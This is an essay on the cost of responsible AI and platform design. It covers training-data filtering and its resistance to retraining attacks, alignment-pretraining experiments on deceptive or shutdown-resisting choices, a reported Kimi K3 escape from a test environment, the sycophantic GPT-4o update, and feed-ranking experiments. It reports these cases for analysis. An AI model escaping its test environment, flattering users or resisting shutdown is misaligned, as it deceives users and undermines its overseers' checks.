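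O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering also protects open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and alter. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A simple program searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept many of them.

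The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Models trained on the filtered data had much less knowledge of the hazardous subject, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hazardous biology text, in about 10,000 steps. Attackers can typically undo other safeguards within several hundred steps. The filtered models were much more resistant, although the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. The researchers think an attacker would have more trouble getting suitable text than computing power. The research datasets and tests the researchers used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

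The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous information well when given a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web could therefore recover some of what the developer removed. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented the models from using such passages, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both retrained and given the passages.

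O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could remove the knowledge from the model, put it in a separate database and give access only to customers it trusts, such as a vaccine laboratory. It would then keep most of the revenue from legitimate users, but would have to check who they are.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. The researchers tested it on medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous field. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model, filtering was equivalent to a 7,000-fold reduction in the computing power used to learn medicine, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This is encouraging for developers who want to keep knowledge of nerve agents out of a model, but it also shows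 that a filter could badly damage a product by removing something customers want, such as medical knowledge from a model sold to hospitals.

### Adding examples of good conduct

Hagendorff mostly wants to change how models behave, and filtering seems to work less well for that. Other researchers found that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that how well filtering works depends on what the developer is trying to remove. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees them won't learn it. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, and a model may need examples of it to learn what to avoid.

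*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared removing bad examples from training data with adding good ones. It studied misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Training data contains many stories and articles about AI systems that do this, and the researchers suspected that models learn to imitate them.

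Researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent artificial documents to the ordinary data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one version, and behaving well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

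| Training data | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped far more, including in scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. Many of these documents described an AI system that considered the wrong action and rejected it. The advantage remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary data. Even the model trained on extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one after this later training, which fits the suspicion that models may learn from bad conduct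 how to avoid it.

These results suggest changing Hagendorff's method. A developer who wants a more considerate chatbot or a safer car may do better by adding demonstrations of good conduct than by excluding data from people who behave badly. Adding demonstrations would also avoid most of the tracking and ranking.

When the researchers added the good examples, the average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47 per cent, depending on when they added them. Removing discussion of AI lowered it to 48 per cent. Tice and colleagues could not afford to train each version several times, so they don't know how much of this was due to chance. They call the loss minimal, but two to four points could matter to a company whose rivals have nearly the same scores.

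The computing cost can be very small. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, or roughly $50,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. But the researchers got most of the benefit by training a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them good examples. The original run used 550 billion tokens, so at the same price per token the extra training would cost about $90, plus the cost of writing the documents. After assistant training, the model with the extra training chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for the one that had seen good examples throughout.

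Choosing the better of two written options is very different from behaving well on real tasks, and the models were too small for a realistic trial. Most of the scenarios also concerned deception and power, where a company's interests usually match the public's. For example, no business wants a product that resists being switched off. The experiment gives no reason to think that a company would use the same technique to make a chatbot less flattering if flattery kept customers coming back.

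### A commercial model with less hacking skill

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI applied this kind of selection to a product, its new open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was good enough at breaking into software to worry the company. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to extend what freely available models could do.

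Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released model solved 81 per cent. The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent.

The public benefit of Moonshot's restraint depends on what attackers could get elsewhere. DeepSeek's rival open model, which attackers can use for free, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. On this measure, Moonshot kept the best score available to them 4.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been. That benefit would disappear if another company released a model that scored above 90 per cent, which is the problem of acting alone that Askell and colleagues described. Moonshot's decision did at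 least avoid setting a new record for others to beat.

Moonshot's cuts were probably shallower than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot mostly withheld further training material on hacking from a model that already had some knowledge of it. Somebody who downloads the weights might be able to train the model on that material, and Moonshot cannot recall a model after its release.

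There is little sign that the decision hurt the product. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 per cent. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to become the best open-weight model. The weights are now available on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. These scores don't show how the cuts affected performance, because that would require a coding score for the version without them.

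Most customers would probably not miss the lost skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes the model for coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Security firms are an exception because they look for flaws in their clients' software by trying to exploit them. Some may prefer DeepSeek's model.

Moonshot also had its own reasons to be careful. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had attracted scrutiny after it escaped from a test environment to look up answers online. A company in that position could easily decide that less trouble with governments was worth losing some hacking ability. In the test for a single firm, the avoided trouble belongs in *l*. The decision may therefore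 have been profit-compatible, whatever part conscience played.

### Consent and licences

Developers can also select data by whether its creators agreed to its use. This protects writers and photographers more than it protects the model's users, and a model trained this way may be no more truthful or considerate than any other.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile*, eight terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power but without this restriction on their data.

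A company would have to give up more than this comparison suggests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the Common Pile models were well behind the models of similar size that Alibaba was training on 36 trillion tokens by 2025. They were relatively good at code and factual knowledge but weaker on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because people rarely put an open licence on casual writing about their lives. Checking licences is also laborious, since people often repost others' work under a licence they had no right to grant. And a programmer who shared code freely in 2010 was hardly agreeing to its use in training a commercial chatbot.

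In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature*, Sony researchers Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) present FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people photographed gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their images later. Developers use the set to check whether a vision system works equally well for different groups.

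With FHIBE, Sony accepted a much smaller dataset than those taken from the web without permission, which can contain billions of images. FHIBE is useful for testing a large model but far too small to train one. The right to withdraw is also much easier to honour in a test set, because the photograph can simply be deleted, whereas a model that has already learned from it may need retraining.

### What a company can afford

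Filtering the data is rarely the main expense. The computing power needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, while the computing power needed for training grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model. If O'Brien and colleagues had used the same filter and data for a model a hundred times larger, the classifier's share of the computing power would have fallen from 0.83 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. Adding good examples late in training costs even less. A company that can afford to train a large model can't plausibly cite cost as a reason for doing neither.

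The larger cost is the revenue a company loses when its product can no longer do something. This loss is part of *c* in the test for a single firm. A company that sells coding assistants loses almost no revenue by removing text about biological weapons, and it reduces its risk of contributing to a disaster. If the same filter also removes ordinary virology, it is expensive for a company that sells to drug researchers. Restricting training to licensed text removes much of a general chatbot company's data, and is worth the money only if the company expects large copyright claims or has customers who insist on licensed text.

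Hagendorff's feed would be cheap to build, because the platform already records how fast people scroll and what they click, and giving some of those clicks less weight would take little computing power. But running it could greatly reduce the platform's advertising revenue, because a recommender that stopped learning from quick, emotional reactions would probably hold people's attention less well. None of these training experiments measured how large that loss would be.

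## Tests on live feeds, chatbots and driverless cars

A company can estimate what a responsible change would cost by trying it on some of its users. In an A/B test, it gives the changed product to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. Since only chance decides who gets which version, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the change.

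Suppose a platform with 100 million users gives a calmer feed to one million of them and compares them with another million. The first group opens the app an average of 4.95 times a day, and the second 5.00 times. If visits vary between people with a standard deviation of 5, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.007, so the gap of 0.05 is real. The managers now know that giving everyone the calmer feed would mean about 5 million fewer visits a day.

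Before the test, the argument was about whether to make public debate less angry. Now opponents of the change can cite a precise number of lost visits, while supporters have only their arguments. A survey could show whether users feel less angry, but it cannot measure everything the change might do for the public. Users with the calmer feed and users without it live in the same country and vote in the same elections, so if the calmer feed made politics less bitter for everyone, both groups would benefit equally and the test would find no difference. Lost visits also appear within days, while a user whom the angrier feed would drive away next year still counts as a regular visitor today.

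A test can also show that a change costs less than managers feared, so it matters how large the loss is on real platforms.

### What hostile posts are worth to a platform

Researchers can run similar tests from outside a company with a browser extension, a small program that alters the web pages its user sees. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them. Text counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would find it rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid 7 per cent of what the group would otherwise have seen.

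Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2 per cent. The number of advertisements people saw fell by 27 per cent on Facebook and 6 per cent on Twitter. Assuming that revenue falls in proportion to time would have badly underestimated Facebook's loss, although estimates from so few people are imprecise. At the price the researchers used, $6.72 per thousand advertisements, the average Facebook user in the group brought in about 65 cents less over the six weeks, which would come to $65 million across 100 million users.

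People in the treated group gave some of the lost time to competitors, spending 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Their own posts were also less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter, which benefits readers but doesn't directly earn the platform any money.

Advertisers might make up the difference by paying more to appear in a calmer feed. The researchers doubt it, though they have only anecdotal evidence. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers worried about what would appear beside their brands. The price of a thousand advertisements fell from about $1.75 to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 by 2024.

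A platform can also move hostile posts further down the feed without hiding them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025. They used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of them moved down the feed. The full experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with no change to the feed for the first three.

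People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as the average drift in American attitudes over three years or more, but the researchers measured it the day after the experiment, and it may have faded quickly.

They found no statistically significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and suggest that any effect would be small. But their figures don't rule out an effect large enough to concern any platform. People with the calmer feed liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent. Their rates were 16 and 38 per cent lower than the control group's, though differences of that size could be due to chance in a study this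 small.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a much larger and longer test, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American presidential election. They compared the usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives. Two of these ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two also ranked insults and outrage lower. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or that both sides might value. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

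Across all five feeds, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's managers found the same result in their own tests, they could adopt a less divisive feed for purely commercial reasons. However, the feed of posts chosen to appeal to both parties reduced time on X.

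Stray and colleagues conclude that commercial pressures don't rule out healthier feeds. This is plausible for changes of this kind, but they measured time spent rather than revenue, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that the two can diverge. Differences in what the two experiments changed probably explain some of the difference in time spent. Hiding posts leaves people with less to read, while most of the feeds in the larger study gave them something else to read.

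Cruder changes can cost a company far more by reducing how much people use its platform. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a month-long experiment that altered one platform's recommendations. The average user saw 14 toxic posts instead of 19, but spent about four and a half hours on the platform instead of nearly seven. The number of toxic posts per hour rose slightly, from about 2.7 to 3.1, so the total fell because people used the platform less.

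### Whether users want what holds their attention

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether people click on what they want, as a platform might argue in defence of its ranking. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing extra for doing so. There was some evidence that they would want more money to read hateful posts again, but no such evidence for merely profane posts. People may open a hateful argument out of curiosity and still wish they hadn't seen it.

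*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter showed users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's ranked feed for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet without knowing which list it came from.

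Tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users said they felt worse about those opponents after reading the ranked tweets. Overall, they valued the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they valued the political tweets the ranking chose less (by 0.18). Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. A company that relied on those tests would keep showing people political posts they say they don't want.

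The researchers also built a feed for each user from the ten tweets that person valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties between equally valued tweets in favor of the less hostile ones. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands might do better.

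*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the ranking goes wrong. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values in their feeds. People tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values (a correlation of 0.30), but X tended to promote the posts from those accounts that matched less well (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

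The researchers think replies are responsible. People often reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If they are right, a user who replies to object to a post leads the system to show more posts like it. The researchers had records of likes, reposts and replies from only 149 people, and they say others still need to test the explanation directly.

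Asking users what they want need not be bad for business. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers to rank content can make people more likely to return. But the platforms have used such answers sparingly, partly because people fill in surveys far less often than they click.

A less hostile feed can leave its readers feeling worse. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that followed 664 people and hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts doesn't by itself explain the result.

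The treated group also became lonelier. The researchers suggest that many toxic posts come from people the user knows or identifies with, so hiding those posts removes some of the user's company. This result surprised them, and it needs to be replicated. Stray and colleagues made smaller changes to many more people's feeds and found no effect on well-being. But a platform that hides abuse might lose money and make its users lonelier. The main reason to hide abuse would then be to benefit the people it targets, many of whom may never see the feed in question.

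### What outsiders can and cannot test

The experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* depended on the platform's cooperation. The other teams changed or recorded feeds through a browser and did not need that cooperation, so they could run tests that a company might refuse for fear of embarrassment. However, an extension works only in a desktop browser, while most people read social media on their phones, and those willing to install one may not be typical. Even the heavy desktop users in the toxicity experiment did more than a third of their Facebook and Twitter browsing on other devices.

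An extension also mostly rearranges posts that the platform has already chosen, and Stray and colleagues could work with only the top 30 to 50 at a time. They also could not change what people write. If a whole platform promoted constructive posts, politicians and journalists would have a reason to produce more of them, but a test on a few thousand readers cannot measure this effect. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did. The effect on revenue is harder to predict, because users bored by a calm feed today might enjoy it once people had learned to write for it.

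Researchers who work with a platform can change its actual ranking for many more people. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* describes one of several experiments conducted with Meta during the 2020 election. In it, 23,377 Facebook users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. They encountered less uncivil language, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the time they spent on Facebook did not measurably change either.

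Another of these experiments removed posts that other users had reshared. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that this reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent. It also reduced clicks and reactions and left people knowing less about the news, but again polarisation did not change significantly.

These results are compatible with those of Piccardi and colleagues, who targeted hostile posts directly. A post from a like-minded source may be civil, and a reshared post may be a useful news report. But the choice of what to test strongly affects the results, and in joint research the company helps make that choice.

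### What Facebook did with its own tests

Facebook can test changes on millions of people, and leaked documents show what its managers did with some of the results. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He presented the change as a sacrifice, warning that people would spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in the documents that the company had a second motive, because comments and other interactions had been declining and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

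Under the new system, a like was worth one point and a significant comment or message was worth 30. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests that August found that the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. The change therefore partly served Facebook's own interests. It also rewarded angry posts, because they get many comments. One Polish political party told Facebook that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent.

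Facebook's data scientists proposed to stop favouring posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. Early tests on political and health information had reduced the spread of falsehoods, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was willing to test the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was by then a measure of engagement.

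In a second case from 2020, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that demoting these posts made them less visible but also reduced the number of times people opened Facebook. An internal summary read: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits, and managers approved it.

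Under the single-firm test, Facebook rejected a version with a measurable *c* and adopted one whose *c* was about zero. A company spokesman said Facebook never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Roose and colleagues don't say how many visits the stronger version lost, so the sacrifice Facebook rejected may have been large or trivial. Zuckerberg did agree to give reliable news more prominence after the November election, when false claims of fraud were spreading. Some staff wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but executives said they had always meant it to be temporary.

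Fear of lost visits does not explain every refusal. The decision about "superusers" that Hagendorff described as a rejection probably concerned a plan called Sparing Sharing. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes the plan in more detail. It would have reduced the spread of posts favoured by the most active accounts. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence on Facebook's ranking than someone who did so with 15, and the most active accounts were unusually partisan. Some seemed to be automated or run by several people working in shifts.

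Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that this would be unfair to people who were simply enthusiastic. People who heard him recalled him giving the example of a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Executives also worried that such changes would affect conservatives more, at a time when Republicans were accusing Facebook of bias. The recorded objections concerned fairness and politics more than revenue. Zuckerberg went ahead with the change but cut its strength by 80 per cent.

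In another internal test, in February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off the ranking for 0.05 per cent of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), their experience got worse, yet Facebook made more money from them, perhaps because they had to scroll past more advertisements to find anything interesting. Facebook kept the ranking despite the lower short-term revenue, presumably because it expected annoyed users to leave eventually, which would hurt its business.

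### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how favorable test results led to the mistaken decision to release it.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning used several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

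The updated model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users, which measured their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines discouraged it. The company had to weigh the testers' doubts against the users' approval, and it decided to release the model.

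The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions it gives the model. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when an A/B test looks good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try new models early, and announce even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

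Users approved of the model in the test, but OpenAI found it unacceptable two days after the full release. Users may have approved because each saw only their own conversations. Praise for a business plan can seem deserved until its author learns that the model praises everyone else's plan too. Cheng and colleagues later found in experiments that people rated flattering advice more highly and often thought it objective, so OpenAI's test result was probably not a fluke.

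OpenAI quickly withdrew a model that its test users liked, which is some evidence that a company will overrule its own figures. But OpenAI does not report whether people used ChatGPT more or less during those four days, so outsiders can't tell whether the withdrawal hurt its business. The flattery was also obvious enough to embarrass the company. A milder version that raised users' ratings a little might have passed every test OpenAI had at the time without giving anyone a reason to complain.

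### Driverless cars

Hagendorff used self-driving cars as his example of a product for which profit and responsibility coincide. The best evidence so far comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. The company gives over half a million rides a week, which shows that many people will pay for the service. This doesn't prove that they choose it for its safety, since some may just like having the car to themselves.

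A good average can also hide a specific fault. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets.

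Waymo lost all its driverless freeway business over conduct that, by its account, had hurt nobody. California could identify the cars, the place and the mistake, and it had the power to stop the service until the company fixed the problem. Under those conditions, a driverless car company can't sell rides unless they are safe, whatever its passengers think. Waymo's nationwide pause went further than California's order required, perhaps because the company was cautious for its own reasons or wanted to avoid similar orders elsewhere.

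### Harm that reaches the company and harm that does not

Passengers notice when a car drives badly, and they can book another taxi next time. Pedestrians do not have that choice, but the time, place and car owner in a crash are known, so an injured pedestrian can sue and the state can intervene. In both cases the harm soon costs the company money. The more responsible design will then usually perform better in an A/B test or have a better safety record, and managers can choose it for commercial reasons alone.

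Users may enjoy angry posts and flattering advice, or at least keep using the product that supplies them. Much of the harm falls on someone else, such as the target of an abusive post. It can also build up slowly. If a user comes to depend on a chatbot over a year, a two-week test will record only that she liked it and came back. Even if she could later show that she was worse off, she would have trouble proving which update caused it. Lawsuits over chatbots may eventually make companies pay for some of this harm, but only long after they have decided what to release.

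The type of product does not determine whether causing harm will lose a company customers. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance harms a patient who never booked a ride, and its passenger may not notice. A chatbot that gives an accountant the wrong total, however, will quickly lose a customer. Companies can also make slow harm easier to detect, for example by keeping a small group of users on the old version for a year and comparing how they fare with users of the new one. That would cost little, but the company would still have to decide what to do if the new version was more profitable and worse for people.

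## Audits and statistics on what firms promised and did

To find out whether responsible companies generally earn less than others, researchers have to compare many companies, because an A/B test measures only the effect of one change to one product. Management scholars had been making such comparisons for decades before anyone graded an AI company.

### Whether responsible companies earn more

*Does It Pay to Be Good... and Does It Matter?* (Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 2009) combined 251 studies of the link between companies' social performance, such as how much they pollute or give to charity, and their financial performance. The average correlation was 0.13 and the median 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The link was weaker still in the 106 studies from the most recent decade covered.

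Across the studies, the weighted average correlation between corporate responsibility and profit was 0.11. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in a group of 200 companies, 53 or 54 of the 100 more responsible ones would also be among the 100 more profitable, compared with 50 by chance. Responsible companies don't seem to earn less on average, but an investor would learn very little about a company's profits from its conduct.

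Another meta-analysis, by Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, produced a much higher correlation, which TIAS's *Corporate social and financial performance* (2008) gives as 0.36. This is a "true score" correlation, an estimate of what researchers would find if they could measure social and financial performance perfectly. They calculate it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If half the variation in each measure is noise, for example, an observed 0.13 becomes 0.26. The correction makes sense when the errors are random. But people asked to rate a company's responsibility may be influenced by its profits, and the correction would then magnify a correlation that was already too high.

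Later reviews have not overturned this finding. *Environmental, social and governance (ESG) activity and firm performance* also concludes that most meta-analyses point to a statistical link between the two. In *Beyond "Does it Pay to be Green?"*, Dixon-Fowler, Slater and colleagues say that research on environmental performance generally finds a positive relationship, with exceptions, so they ask when it pays to be green rather than whether.

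The correlation doesn't show that responsibility causes profit. Campbell expected financially healthy firms to behave better, and that effect alone could produce these figures. Good managers could also produce them by improving both working conditions and sales. Comparing responsibility in one year with profit a few years later doesn't fully solve the problem, because profitable companies tend to stay profitable.

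Companies also choose which responsible things to do. In the test for a single firm, managers will readily approve a change if *r* + *l* covers *c*, and will often reject it otherwise. The studies therefore probably include many more changes that paid for themselves than changes that didn't. A video platform that insulates its offices but doesn't retrain its recommender may look both responsible and profitable, and nobody will learn what the retraining would have cost.

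Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh checked whether particular conditions strengthened the link, and the exposure of misdeeds stood out as the exception. This suggests that getting caught affects a company's finances more than doing good does, or, in terms of the test, that *l* is easier to detect than *r*.

### Companies that signed a pledge

Bebchuk and Tallarita found that the Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge to deliver value to all stakeholders had hardly changed what companies wrote in their governance documents. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024) examined what the companies did and found no evidence that signatories had treated stakeholders better than their peers did, before or after signing.

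According to Altiorem's *Do socially responsible firms walk the talk?*, the signatories broke environmental and labour laws much more often than their peers, emitted carbon at higher rates and relied more on government subsidies.

Dammann and Lawrence, in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same pledge. Signatories scored better on their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, both when they signed and later. They were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

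The choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement. Dammann and Lawrence used scores from Refinitiv, a financial data company that relies heavily on what companies publish about themselves. A company with a large sustainability department can score well while breaking the law more often than its rivals. Records of violations are harder for a company to control, although they also depend on what regulators investigate. Raghunandan and Rajgopal seem to measure conduct more directly, so their evidence is stronger. But leaving Russia cost companies revenue, so it is a rare measure of whether a company will act responsibly at its own expense, even if sanctions and public anger were also pushing other companies to leave.

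Nobody can enforce the pledge. In a Columbia Business School article, Rajgopal asks why anyone should bother with commitments that people can't be held to. He thinks customers are the best remaining check and cites the boycotts of Nike over child labour, but customers can act only on what they find out.

### Commitments to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated images and audio.

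Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. A company earned a point on a question if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

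The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

Companies were evidently most willing to keep the commitments that helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they also advertise. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

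Companies whose models did not generate images or audio got full marks for labelling such content, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. The average among the eight companies that did have such models was 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. For example, Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

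A company could also score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. It could, for example, guard its model weights well but publish nothing about how. The paper gives two different averages for weight security, 17 and 23 per cent, because Palantir has no points in the text and full marks in the table. With so few companies, a single disputed case can noticeably change the result.

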